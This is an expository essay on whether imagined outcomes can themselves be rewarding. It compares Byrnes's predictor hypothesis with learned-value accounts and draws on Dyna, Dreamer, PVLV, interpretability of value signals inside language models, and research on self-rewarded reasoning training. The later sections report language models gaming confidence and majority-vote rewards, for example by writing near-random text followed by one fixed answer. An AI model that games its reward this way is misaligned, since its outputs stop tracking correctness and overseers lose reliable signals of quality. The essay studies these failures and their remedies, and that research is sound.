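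The same arithmetic applies to Byrnes's predictor. If it fires 10,000 times a day when nobody is present, each firing is a chance to learn that imagined approval differs from real approval. Even at a learning rate of 0.001, one day without real approval would reduce the predictor to less than a ten-thousandth of its strength. His account of pride therefore requires either a learning rate much closer to zero during imagination or imagined approval that is far rarer than he suggests.

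Some psychologists describe pride in similar terms. Estrada (2018), a news report from the University of California, Santa Barbara, quotes Daniel Sznycer, who led a study of pride, calling it "an internal reward" that draws people towards acts others will value. His co-author Leda Cosmides adds that people can't just act and find out afterwards what brings approval. Forecasting approval would therefore be useful, but the brain's forecast could be either a learned value or a reward signal.

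Byrnes's own evidence here is introspective. When someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels an urge to reread it, and he thinks he is enjoying each paragraph through that reader's eyes. Rereading teaches him little, so he doubts it is useful in itself. The urge suggests that recalling praise can be motivating more than once, but borrowed value that hasn't yet faded could also explain a few rereadings.

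### Tofu, feta and other people's feelings

Byrnes disagrees with Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, about whether such responses can last without a special mechanism. Their dispute concerns empathy, which Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* is a side effect of how mammals learn.

He argues that the brain needs a learned reward model because no animal can experience the reward of every possible situation. This model predicts reward from the state of the brain's world model, and is roughly what Byrnes would call a value estimate. The world model represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" with partly overlapping patterns, because storing every concept separately for oneself and others would be wasteful. A reward model that generalises smoothly will therefore assign some negative value to her pain, even if the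 underlying reward function is entirely selfish. Evolution doesn't have to create this tendency, though it can strengthen or suppress it.

Millidge predicts from this that empathy should be stronger towards those who resemble us. He cites large studies in which people empathised less with species more distantly related to humans, and experiments in which rats gave up food when pulling the lever for it would shock another rat. Both findings fit his theory, but neither is decisive. An innate circuit that responds to signs of distress would probably also respond more to animals whose faces and cries resemble our own. The rats may simply have found another rat's cries unpleasant.

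In the comments on that essay, Byrnes objected that the effect should disappear with training. Suppose a person's reward model predicts the taste of chocolate when someone else eats some. No taste follows, and after enough of these errors the model learns to distinguish eating chocolate from watching someone else eat it. *Against empathy-by-default* makes the same point with tofu and feta, which look alike and can both be picked up with a fork. A child who loves tofu may at first be inclined to like feta, but only until the first bite or until somebody explains that it is a different food. Adults have separate opinions about the two. By the same logic, a baby who enjoys being hugged might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but Byrnes expects learning to eliminate the effect almost at once.

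One reader suggested that kindness might keep its value because it continues to be rewarded. In most settings, people who are nice to others receive good things in return, so a learner who expects this is often right. The same process sustains the value of money. Byrnes replied that people drop other habits as soon as they stop being useful, so self-interested kindness should disappear when betrayal brings greater benefits. He added that wearing comfortable shoes is nearly always a good idea, yet nobody treats it as a moral duty. His examples make it unlikely that rewards from others explain all of empathy, but they don't rule out that such rewards contribute.

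The tofu argument also applies to upstream generalisation. A fear predictor is a learning system, and the thought of a spider is at least as easy to tell from the sight of one as tofu is from feta. If the predictor learned from every occasion, it would soon respond only to the sight. Generalisation upstream of the reward signal therefore makes a thought rewarding, but not permanently.

Byrnes anticipates this in his essay, which makes an exception for any evolved mechanism that prevents the correction. He believes the brain has one. In his reply to Millidge, he suggested that the brain can detect when a thought simulates someone else's feelings and then withhold the error signal. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a more detailed version of this idea, in which learning stops during imagination. His argument against Millidge is therefore consistent with his own theory only if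 learning does stop at those times.

He also defends his view with a guess that the brain devotes about 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to judging when to cringe. The small cringe predictor might be unable to separate real from imagined cases that the much larger value system separates easily, which could explain why adults still wince when they see a stranger punched in the stomach. But a predictor that can't separate the cases can still learn to respond less to both, and its response should become very weak if imagined cases vastly outnumber real ones.

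Millidge and Byrnes disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Millidge also describes a separate system around the amygdala that predicts bodily reactions, and he thinks other circuits may turn its signals into positive or negative reward depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes proposes nearly the same arrangement. They still disagree about whether the response would survive without a mechanism built to protect it.

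Habituation might help decide the question. Millidge says people lose empathy after repeated exposure to suffering, as we would expect if the predictor unlearns. Byrnes suspects they mostly learn to direct their attention elsewhere, though he admits this isn't obvious. An experiment could have habituated observers attend closely to someone's pain. Their old reaction should return if they had only learned to direct their attention elsewhere, but stay weak if the predictor had changed.

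### Does the compliment need this mechanism?

Explaining the compliment doesn't require upstream generalisation, because good news would produce a positive prediction error under either theory. The theories diverge when approval can't lead to anything. Suppose you discover that a teacher who died years ago once praised you in a private letter. Your prospects haven't changed, but many people would be delighted. On Byrnes's account, the thought of the teacher's approval activates predictors that were trained on living people. Borrowed value can also explain the delight, because approval has usually been followed by good things and the learner may generalise too widely. The first reading therefore does little to distinguish the theories. As in the repetition test, the useful evidence would be whether recalling the letter is still rewarding the hundredth time, provided nobody had rewarded you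 for remembering it.

### Comparison with models of Pavlovian learning

Byrnes's ideas about learned predictors that drive dopamine owe much to a family of published models called PVLV, short for "primary value, learned value". O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007) proposed the original version in *PVLV* as an alternative to temporal-difference learning. It divides learning between two systems. The primary value system learns to expect rewards such as food, essentially following the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The learned value system learns about the cues that precede those rewards.

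The model resembles Byrnes's predictor most clearly in its anatomy. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), which extends the model, describes how part of the amygdala learns to associate a cue with food or water. Areas such as the lateral hypothalamus provide the training signal when the animal receives the reward. Afterwards, the cue activates the amygdala, which triggers dopamine. Byrnes likewise describes an innate circuit that supervises a learned predictor, which then sends its output back down to deeper regions.

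There is some evidence for separating the two systems. Byrnes notes in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that if dopamine followed simple temporal-difference learning, the burst at a light that predicts juice should grow as fast as the burst at the juice shrinks. In experiments, it grows faster. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, developed the latest version of PVLV partly to explain findings that don't fit a simple prediction error. *Timing and expectation of reward*, which presents a competing model, criticises earlier versions of PVLV for relying on a timing signal without explaining how the brain would adjust it to different delays.

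According to *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014), PVLV also limits learning in the learned value system, whose connections change only when a primary reward is present or expected. This resembles Byrnes's pause, except that it depends on whether a thought creates an expectation of reward. A daydream that creates no expectation of cake would not change the connections, so the thought could keep its power. If a thought made a person really expect cake, learning could occur, and the cake's absence would weaken the connections. Thoughts that raise false hope should therefore lose their power faster than pure fantasies, which researchers could test.

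But PVLV doesn't imply that thoughts are rewarding in Byrnes's sense. In the 2014 version, dopamine reflects changes in the learned value system's activity. If a thought raises that activity by 0.8, it causes a dopamine burst, and when the thought ends and activity falls by 0.8, dopamine dips by the same amount. The burst and dip cancel over the whole daydream, as they do in the cake loop without discounting. Byrnes's account also requires a predicted bodily reaction to enter the calculation of reward itself, so that the thought yields a net gain. PVLV supports the existence of the predictor but not its role in calculating reward.

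Strong evidence supports several parts of the hypothesis. Animals have innate reactions to simple sights, smells and tastes. They also learn to produce bodily reactions to cues, as Pavlov's dogs did, and the amygdala takes part in this learning. In one experiment, rats suddenly sought out a salty taste they had always disliked once their bodies lacked salt, which shows that a cue's appeal can depend on current bodily need as well as past reward.

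The more specific claims remain conjectures. Nobody has identified a circuit in the human brain that turns imagined approval into a reward signal, or shown that such a circuit's predictor stops learning during imagination. Byrnes himself regards the innate detectors and short-term predictors as firmly established, feels fairly good about the role of attention and learning rates, and describes the specific social circuits he proposes as speculative and at best oversimplified.

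He suggests that researchers could find an innate detector for faces or other signs of company, trace which cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem it connects to, and study those cells one group at a time. His best guess is a region called the medial preoptic hypothalamus. The key test would be to record from the cells while the animal is alone. If they responded to a reminder of an absent companion, and still responded after hundreds of reminders that no companion had followed, the predictor would have passed a test that learned values usually fail. Researchers would still have to show that the cells' activity acts as a reward, for example by checking whether the animal works to trigger it.

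## Artificial agents that learn from imagined experience

Engineers know which algorithm their machines run, so they can build a learner that practises on imagined experience and measure what it learns. Richard Sutton, who co-invented temporal-difference learning, did this in 1990 with a design called Dyna. A Dyna agent acts, learns a world model from the results, and then updates its values from simulated steps in the same way as from real ones. The model supplies the next state and the reward for each simulated step. In the loop below, Q is the value of taking a given action in a given state.

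```
repeat:
    choose an action in the current state and carry it out
    observe the real reward r and the next state
    new Q = Q + α × (r + γ × best Q in the next state − Q)
    store in the model: this state and action led to this r and next state

    repeat N times:
        pick a remembered state and an action
        look up r and the next state in the model
        update Q with the same formula
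```

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna in a maze of 54 squares with a reward of 1 at the goal. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, the agent usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Without imagined steps, it took far longer, because each trip taught it only one more step of the route, working back from the goal. Both agents received the same reward for reaching the goal. The imagined steps spread the effect of that reward to earlier squares faster, but added no reward of their own.

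Imagination can also speed up extinction. Suppose an agent has learned that opening a cupboard gives it cake worth 1, and then the cake runs out for good. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no imagination, ten real failures lower the value to about 0.11, as with the bell and the food. A Dyna agent may need only one real failure, which lowers the value to 0.8 and changes the model's record of the reward from 1 to 0. Ten imagined failures then lower the value to about 0.09. But if the agent never opens the cupboard after the cake runs out, its model still predicts cake, and imagined visits can keep pulling the value back towards 1 indefinitely.

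An agent with a world model can still fail to adapt when its environment changes. Sutton closed the maze's short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Agents running the loop above found the new route after about 800 more steps, but an earlier version of Dyna, which stored its policy separately from its values, earned almost no reward in the 2,000 steps after the change.

### Dreamer

A lookup table works for 54 squares but not for camera images, which are almost never the same twice. The best-known modern descendant of Dyna, a series of agents called Dreamer, replaces the table with neural networks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3. One network compresses each image into a short code, or latent representation. A second predicts the next code from the earlier codes and the agent's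 actions. A third, the reward predictor, estimates the agent's current reward from the code. All three learn from recordings of the agent's real experience, including the rewards it received.

Two more networks learn the behaviour: an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. Dreamer starts from a situation in its recordings, runs the actor and the world model together for 16 imagined steps, and adds up the predicted rewards. The critic estimates the rewards that would come after the last step.

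In a simplified example, an agent imagines three steps with predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and its critic assigns the final state a value of 2. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the estimated return is 0.9² × 1 + 0.9³ × 2, or about 2.27. If the critic had assigned the starting state a value of 1.5, the estimated return would exceed that value and training would make the actor more likely to choose those actions, even though the agent had not taken them in the real environment.

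The actor learns only from imagined trajectories. The critic also learns from the recordings and their real rewards, but with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for imagined experience. A new agent's randomly initialized networks could predict large rewards that had no basis, which delayed learning. Hafner and colleagues fixed this by making the reward predictor and critic output zero at the start. A new DreamerV3 agent therefore predicts no reward in its imagined trajectories until it has learned from some real rewards.

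DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, without retuning. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a designed series of easier tasks. Collecting a diamond requires obtaining 12 items in sequence, including tools that the player must craft. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier preprint by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), reports that every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, using one graphics processor for nine days. Expert players need 20 to 30 minutes to find one, according to Scientific American (2025).

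The preprint also reports experiments in which Dreamer's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what its sensors had recorded, and less on learning to predict rewards and values. Its imagination is therefore useful mostly because of knowledge about how the world looks and behaves, which Dreamer can acquire without any reward.

Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without ever acting in the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They labelled the moments when players completed any of 20 tasks, such as obtaining an item, and fitted a reward predictor to those labels. The agent first learned to imitate the players, then practised inside its world model to maximise predicted reward. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent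 of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. An imitation-only agent built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made the iron pickaxe in 11 percent. Dreamer 4 also performed better after practising in its world model than after imitation alone, with the largest gains on the hardest items.

Dreamer 4 shows that an agent's reward predictor can learn from rewards earned by others. Its predictor was trained on events in other players' games, and the agent had received no real reward before the test.

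Researchers continue to refine the Dreamer design. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three Dreamer-based world models, each with its own reward predictor. In *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, Wong (2026) let an agent explore several imagined states in parallel instead of one. The agent scored 4.5 percent higher than standard Dreamer in a simulated game of tag, and its results varied less.

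Robotics researchers have adopted the method because real practice is slow and can break things. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned a video generator into a world model for robot arms and trained a separate network to judge from the imagined frames whether the task had succeeded. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, their starting policy succeeded 40.5 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks raised the success rate to 44.6 percent. Using the same number of attempts to build a world model, then practising inside it, raised the rate to 69.5 percent.

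### What predicted reward shows

These agents support answer (b), that imagined experience can teach much as real experience does. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Training in Imagination* that leading methods update a policy using learned models of what happens next and of reward, without consulting the real environment. But engineers fit the reward model to real rewards, or to labels that stand in for them, so a predicted reward's power to teach still comes from those rewards or labels.

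But Dreamer uses predicted rewards as r, so they don't cancel the way the gains and losses in the cake loop do. If the predictor wrongly predicted a reward of 0.3 for imagining cake, the values in the loop would climb as high as they did when the thought triggered its own reward signal, and stay there until real experience corrected the predictor. An agent that learns from predicted rewards can therefore keep a value for a long time without receiving any real reward.

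But Dreamer credits the predicted reward to the actions it imagines, not to the act of imagining them. An agent that practises mining diamonds in its imagination becomes more likely to mine diamonds, but no more likely to imagine doing so, because the program controls when it imagines and the agent can't choose to. These agents show how an agent can learn useful behaviour from imagining a good outcome, but they don't show that imagining it becomes attractive in itself.

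Dreamer also has the pause in learning that Byrnes's account of the brain requires. Its reward predictor responds to imagined states but learns only from recorded ones, so imagining cannot weaken its predictions. In Dreamer 4, the reward predictor and the world model stay frozen throughout imagined practice. Hafner and colleagues found that also updating the main network during this practice brought small gains, but they then had to keep training the network's predictions to preserve those predictions. This supports Byrnes's argument that a pause is good design. However, a programmer can label each step as real or imagined, while a brain would have to make the distinction itself.

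### When the model is wrong

An agent that learns from imagined rewards can learn to pursue rewards that don't exist. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020; first titled *Hallucinating Value*) shows how this happens even when the predicted rewards are correct. The experiment used a grid with a goal in the middle and a border that the agent could never enter. The only flaw in the agent's world model was that it predicted steps into the border. All squares started with a value of 1, and the agent could never visit the border squares to learn that they were worth less.

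Suppose a square next to the border has a true value of 0.3, the border has a starting value of 1, and γ is 0.9. An imagined step into the border produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 = +0.6, even though the predicted reward is 0. In the experiment, three versions of Dyna learned to head for the border and stopped making progress towards the goal. The value they pursued was a starting guess that imagined steps had spread to real squares, and it didn't come from any earlier reward. A thought can therefore produce a positive prediction error that neither past reward nor a triggered reward signal explains.

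The same problem appeared with ordinary learned models. In two of three standard test tasks, those three versions of Dyna did worse than an agent that did not learn from imagined experience. In the third, balancing a pole, two of them did better. Letting the world model keep learning during the task only partly helped. The agent visits places it overrates and so gathers the evidence to correct its model. It avoids places it underrates, so those errors can persist, and by the same logic mistaken fears should be harder to correct than mistaken hopes.

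Aminmansour and colleagues recommend a version that simulates backwards from a state the agent has actually visited to states that might have led there. It therefore always uses the values of real states to update the values of imagined ones.

Errors in a world model are more dangerous when an agent searches for high imagined returns, because the search tends to find those errors. Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a preference reversal, where the model ranks policy A above policy B although B is better in reality. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when an agent has a large range of policies to choose from, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all equally. The proof doesn't establish how harmful a reversal will be, and a small one may not matter.

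In a robotics example from Jiang and colleagues, a world model predicts a successful grasp, but the real gripper, following the same actions, misses the object. They attribute such failures both to small errors that grow as the model builds each new frame on frames it has already imagined, and to the policy, which as it improves tries actions that were rare in the recordings, where the model is least reliable. *WoVR+* (2026), a follow-up, adds that too much randomness in the robot's exploratory movements makes the false predictions worse.

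Reward models can mislead an agent in the same way. Timor and colleagues show that random errors in predicted reward average out over many imagined trajectories, but systematic ones don't. If the reward model is wrong by at most 0.1 on each step and everything else is exact, the predicted total can be wrong by up to 0.1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.9. They also cite earlier research in which the gap between a learned reward and the true one grew as training optimized the learned reward more strongly. On this analysis, a daydreamer who sometimes imagines too much praise and sometimes too little would still learn roughly the right lesson, but one who always imagines too much would not.

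### Keeping imagination honest

The most direct remedy is to collect new real data. Jiang and colleagues trained a first world model on 1,500 of their 2,500 real attempts, trained the policy inside it, and then updated the model with the remaining 1,000, made by the improved policy. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) uses a similar cycle, and two rounds raised a real robot's success rates on two tasks by 36.7 and 26.6 percent. Guo, Lee and colleagues (*VLAW*, 2026) also use real attempts to correct the world model, partly because demonstrations contain too few failures to learn from. Their robot's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and they attribute an improvement of 11.6 percent to imagined attempts.

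The choice of training data also matters. To avoid "optimistic generations", Hafner and colleagues used ordinary stretches of play to train Dreamer 4's predictions of future frames and left out the clips they had selected for success. A model trained mostly on successful clips would presumably predict success too often.

Errors have less time to build up in short imagined trajectories. If each imagined step had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, about 15 percent of 16-step trajectories would contain an error, compared with more than 99 percent of 512-step ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore begin some imagined attempts near the decisive moment, such as just before a grasp, especially where the current policy has been failing. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns in a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. It attributes this to a short horizon and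 to replanning after every real step. But with a short trajectory, the agent relies more on its value estimate for everything beyond the last step, and that estimate can also be wrong.

A third remedy is to make uncertain predictions less rewarding. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) describes several methods of this type, including one called MOPO. In simplified form, the agent learns from

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

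where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One common way to measure uncertainty is to train several world models and see how far they disagree. If a model predicts a reward of 1 but the uncertainty is 0.8, the agent receives only 0.2 when λ is 1. *HaWMPO* (2026) adjusts the rewards of robots in a similar way, using a network that scores how unrealistic the imagined frames are. The penalty stops the agent from pursuing rewards that its model merely guesses at, but it can also discourage it from trying something new and good.

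*Dream to Remember* (2026) gives robots an imagined reward of 1 on every step at which a frozen classifier labels the task complete. It uses no imagined reward with one of the two world models it discusses, because that model is too inaccurate to use for improving a policy.

### Rewards for not knowing

Changing the sign of the uncertainty term turns the penalty into a curiosity bonus. Sutton gave one version of Dyna a bonus of ε√n, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried an action in a given state in the real environment, and ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.01, the bonus is 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000. Sutton also added the bonus to the reward during imagined steps, so it could raise the value of earlier actions that led to the long-untried one.

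The bonus helped when the maze changed. After 3,000 steps, Sutton opened a shortcut without closing the old route, and only the agent with the bonus found it. Until then, that agent had earned slightly less than it could have because it kept rechecking old options. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem would lead one to expect this loss, since the bonus isn't a difference between potentials.

Later systems base the bonus on other internal quantities. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, list prediction errors, uncertainty and novelty. They note that researchers have used these ideas widely in video games but only to a limited extent in robots.

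Curiosity bonuses are the closest thing in these machines to answer (c). They are true reward signals that depend on what the agent has learned or recorded as well as on outside events. They also show that such a signal can last without external reward. In Sutton's version, imagining an untried action doesn't reduce its bonus, which keeps growing until the agent actually tries it. A bonus based on prediction error instead shrinks as the world model improves. Programmers designed both versions to reward the agent for exploring what it doesn't know, and neither rewards the thought of a good outcome.

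### From machines to brains

Dupoux and colleagues compare these systems with living learners. They describe a toddler who pauses to daydream about ways to use a new toy, and note that the sleeping brain blocks most movement and sensation while its memory and learning systems stay active. They offer these parallels as inspiration for better AI, but the parallels can't establish that the brain applies a Dyna-like update.

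The agents show that learning from predicted reward can work very well. A brain could get some of the same benefits in other ways, for example by using its world model to choose the next action without changing any stored values. Resting rats reactivate patterns of brain activity from routes they have run, much as Dyna revisits remembered states. But that resemblance alone doesn't show that the replay includes a predicted reward or changes what the rat values.

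## Language models: internal value signals and self-generated rewards

Engineers built a critic and a reward predictor into Dreamer, but a language model starts with neither. It learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, so any estimate of value inside it must have emerged from that training or from later training with rewards.

Training changes a language model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it responds, so a reward used in training affects every later conversation. When someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed, and the model computes temporary numbers, called activations, from the text it is given. A pattern in the activations may resemble a prediction error and influence what the model writes next, but its effect ends with the conversation. Evidence of such a pattern is therefore not evidence of a training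 reward, or vice versa.

### A prediction error that nobody programmed

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B while it played a simple text game. Llama's first choice, left or right, led to a state called Apple or Orange and never earned a reward. Its second choice, again left or right, earned a reward shown as a number in the text. The game lasted 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven. Llama scored well above chance and often found the best route. Its weights never changed, so it was learning from the record of earlier rounds. A smaller version of the model stayed near chance.

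The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They calculated the prediction errors that a temporal-difference learner would have made in the same game and searched for features that correlated with them. The best match had a correlation of 0.58, so it shared about a third of its variation with the calculated error. When they switched this feature off, Llama played worse and less like a temporal-difference learner. Switching off the feature least related to the error did not make its play less like a temporal-difference learner's.

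The feature's activation jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward and when it reached an unexpected state. The first move never earned a reward, so the calculated error after that move came entirely from a change in expected value, just as the error on entering the thought does in the cake loop.

In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a learning program in a small grid. It predicted better when the text gave the program's true rewards than when it gave random ones, and switching off four error-like features made its predictions much worse. The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of names generated by a random walk through a network and predicted the next name. Some features tracked a temporal-difference error in predicting which places would come up later, with a correlation of 0.60. Switching off the feature that matched best lowered accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9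 percent. An error-like feature in a language model can therefore relate to predicting things other than reward, much as dopamine seems to matter for learning about events that carry no reward.

Demircan and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each task, so they did not show that Llama has one prediction-error signal that it uses everywhere.

### Signals that follow a model's own reasoning

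Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in models reasoning about mathematics. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from a model's activations whether its final answer would be right. The probe worked about as well when they limited it to fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer, which they called "value neurons".

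Given one problem a model would solve and one it would fail, these neurons could rank the first higher 67 percent of the time before the model had written any of its answer, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Chance is 50 percent, and question length alone gave 62 percent. Predictions improved as the model wrote more of its answer. One model solved 75.2 percent of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Setting the top 1 percent of value neurons to zero in one early layer at a time reduced this to 20.3 percent, averaged over four layers, while doing the same to random neurons left it at 74.6 percent. Factual recall, which the researchers tested for only one layer, barely changed.

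Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary. Some of the chosen neurons may have unusually large activations, and removing such neurons could disrupt reasoning even if they don't represent value.

The researchers measured prediction errors by stopping the model after each paragraph of its reasoning, having it complete the solution several times from that point, and counting how often it succeeded. If a paragraph raises the success rate from 0.3 to 0.8, the error is +0.5, ignoring discounting. A second probe could track these changes using a small share of the model's neurons, which the researchers called "dopamine neurons". The activity of one of these neurons peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. Using this probe to choose among four continuations at each paragraph raised average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1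 percent for choosing at random.

These signals come close to being prediction errors produced by thought alone, because the model's own reasoning triggers them without new information from outside. But a good step does improve the model's chances of success, so a prediction error is enough to explain the signal, as it was with the compliment. The names "value" and "dopamine" refer to a similarity in computation. The experiments measured correct answers and provide no evidence about pleasure.

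Other researchers look for a "direction", a pattern across many neurons, rather than for individual neurons. *The Value Axis* (2026) proposes that earlier findings about confidence and correctness may be parts of one general value direction. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) studied a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones, before and after a model received reinforcement learning. After the training, the direction predicted value better and had more influence on the model's behavior. But swapping the sentence that announced the outcome still reversed 70 percent of the difference between good and bad outcomes. An apparent value signal can therefore be partly a response to wording, which would be a serious problem in any experiment that asks a model to describe something pleasant.

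### Training on confidence and agreement

To train a model to reason, researchers usually have it write several answers to a problem and use a program to reward those that match a known solution. Training then makes the answers that score above the average for that problem more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have replaced the known solution with a measurement of the model itself.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a language model's confidence as its only reward. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The reward measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the answer. With only two possible tokens, equal probabilities would score 0, a 90 percent preference for either token would score 0.51, and a 99 percent preference for either would score 1.61.

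Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, was trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems it solved after training with each of three rewards. GSM8K contains school word problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Before training | Known answers | Majority vote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 61.2 |
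| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 15.3 |

The majority vote in the table follows the method in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The model answers each problem 64 times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. *TTRL* applies this method to the test questions themselves, without using the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

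A vote can produce useful training rewards even when it picks the wrong answer. Suppose that 10 of the 64 answers are 42, one is the correct answer, 36, and the other 53 are scattered among other wrong answers. The ten 42s wrongly get a reward and the 36 wrongly gets none, but the other 53 correctly get zero. On AIME, the vote initially picked the correct answer for only 37 percent of problems, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were right.

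Part of the early gain may also come from better formatting. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B using its own certainty as the reward. After 20 updates, badly formatted answers on MATH500 had fallen from 67 to 3, but the number of correct answers, ignoring format, had barely changed, from 291 to 289.

### How the gains reverse

With longer training, the same rewards often make models worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most models improved for about 20 updates and then declined, some to below where they had started. The models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often show that an argument is being reconsidered, and the researchers conclude that training had made underconfident models overconfident. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving.

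In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw a more dramatic failure with majority voting. On about 17,400 problems, their model at first improved as fast as one trained on known answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then collapsed just as the voting reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This behaviour earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree.

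He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), who include several of TTRL's developers, tested five self-generated rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* All five helped at first and later failed in different ways. One reward based on probability led to very short answers, and two based on uncertainty led to repetitive text. Tuning the settings mostly changed when the decline came. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

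Their explanation is that these rewards sharpen whatever the model already tends to answer. Let p be the share of answers that match the majority. If each round of training ran to completion against a fixed vote, the new share would be

new p = p × e^(1/β) ÷ (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β at 1, a share of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. Real updates cover only part of each step, but they go in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority is right. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a reward for low uncertainty, it switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the rest, it became surer of its first preference.

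*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether wrong majority votes cause a model to deteriorate during training. A model trained on all its majority votes improved and then deteriorated. When the researchers used the true answers to remove the wrong votes, training became stable. The share of correct votes had already been falling before performance dropped, so errors were leading to more errors.

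In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this difference to weights that many problems share, and uses the same explanation for why a model ends up giving the same answer to different problems. Wrong votes alone don't explain either result. With N problems, whatever affects only one of them receives 1/N of the training signal, while a general habit, such as favouring a certain number, receives signal from all of them. When there are few problems, the model settles on a separate answer to each before the habit can grow. Settling takes longer when there are many, so the habit has time to become dominant.

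In Ding's simplified model, where three answers vote on each problem, collapse begins when

λ² × N × G > about 2.6

Here λ is how strongly the shared habit affects each problem, and G is larger when the model gives its most common answer less often. If λ is 0.1 and the model initially gives that answer 60 percent of the time, G is about 0.70 and the limit is roughly 370 problems. At 70 percent, G falls to 0.14 and the limit rises to about 1,900. Ding also trained a small language-model-style network and found that removing the shared habit's influence prevented collapse, while restoring it brought collapse back. His formula ranked the network's runs by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed.

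Most remedies add evidence that the model can't produce by agreeing with itself. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks, which they detect by testing the model on a few problems with known answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check the answers the model gives most often. *Co-rewarding* (2025) still uses no known answers, but it compares different views of the data and separates the source of the reward from the model being trained. It reports that this reduces collapse.

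### A reward that lasts after it stops being useful

Like curiosity bonuses, these self-generated rewards are true reward signals that depend on the learner's own activity. Without outside reward, they rise towards their maximum because no outside event corrects them, whereas borrowed value fades in the repetition test. As they rise, they become less closely related to whether the learner is right.

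The voting reward resembles Byrnes's predictor when the predictor supplies its own supervisory signal. Neither provides a way to detect its own mistakes, because each compares an output with something derived from that output. But the predictor only holds a reaction steady, while the vote strengthens the majority answer each time. By analogy, if a thought could trigger reward in the brain, continued reward would not show that the thought still predicted anything good.

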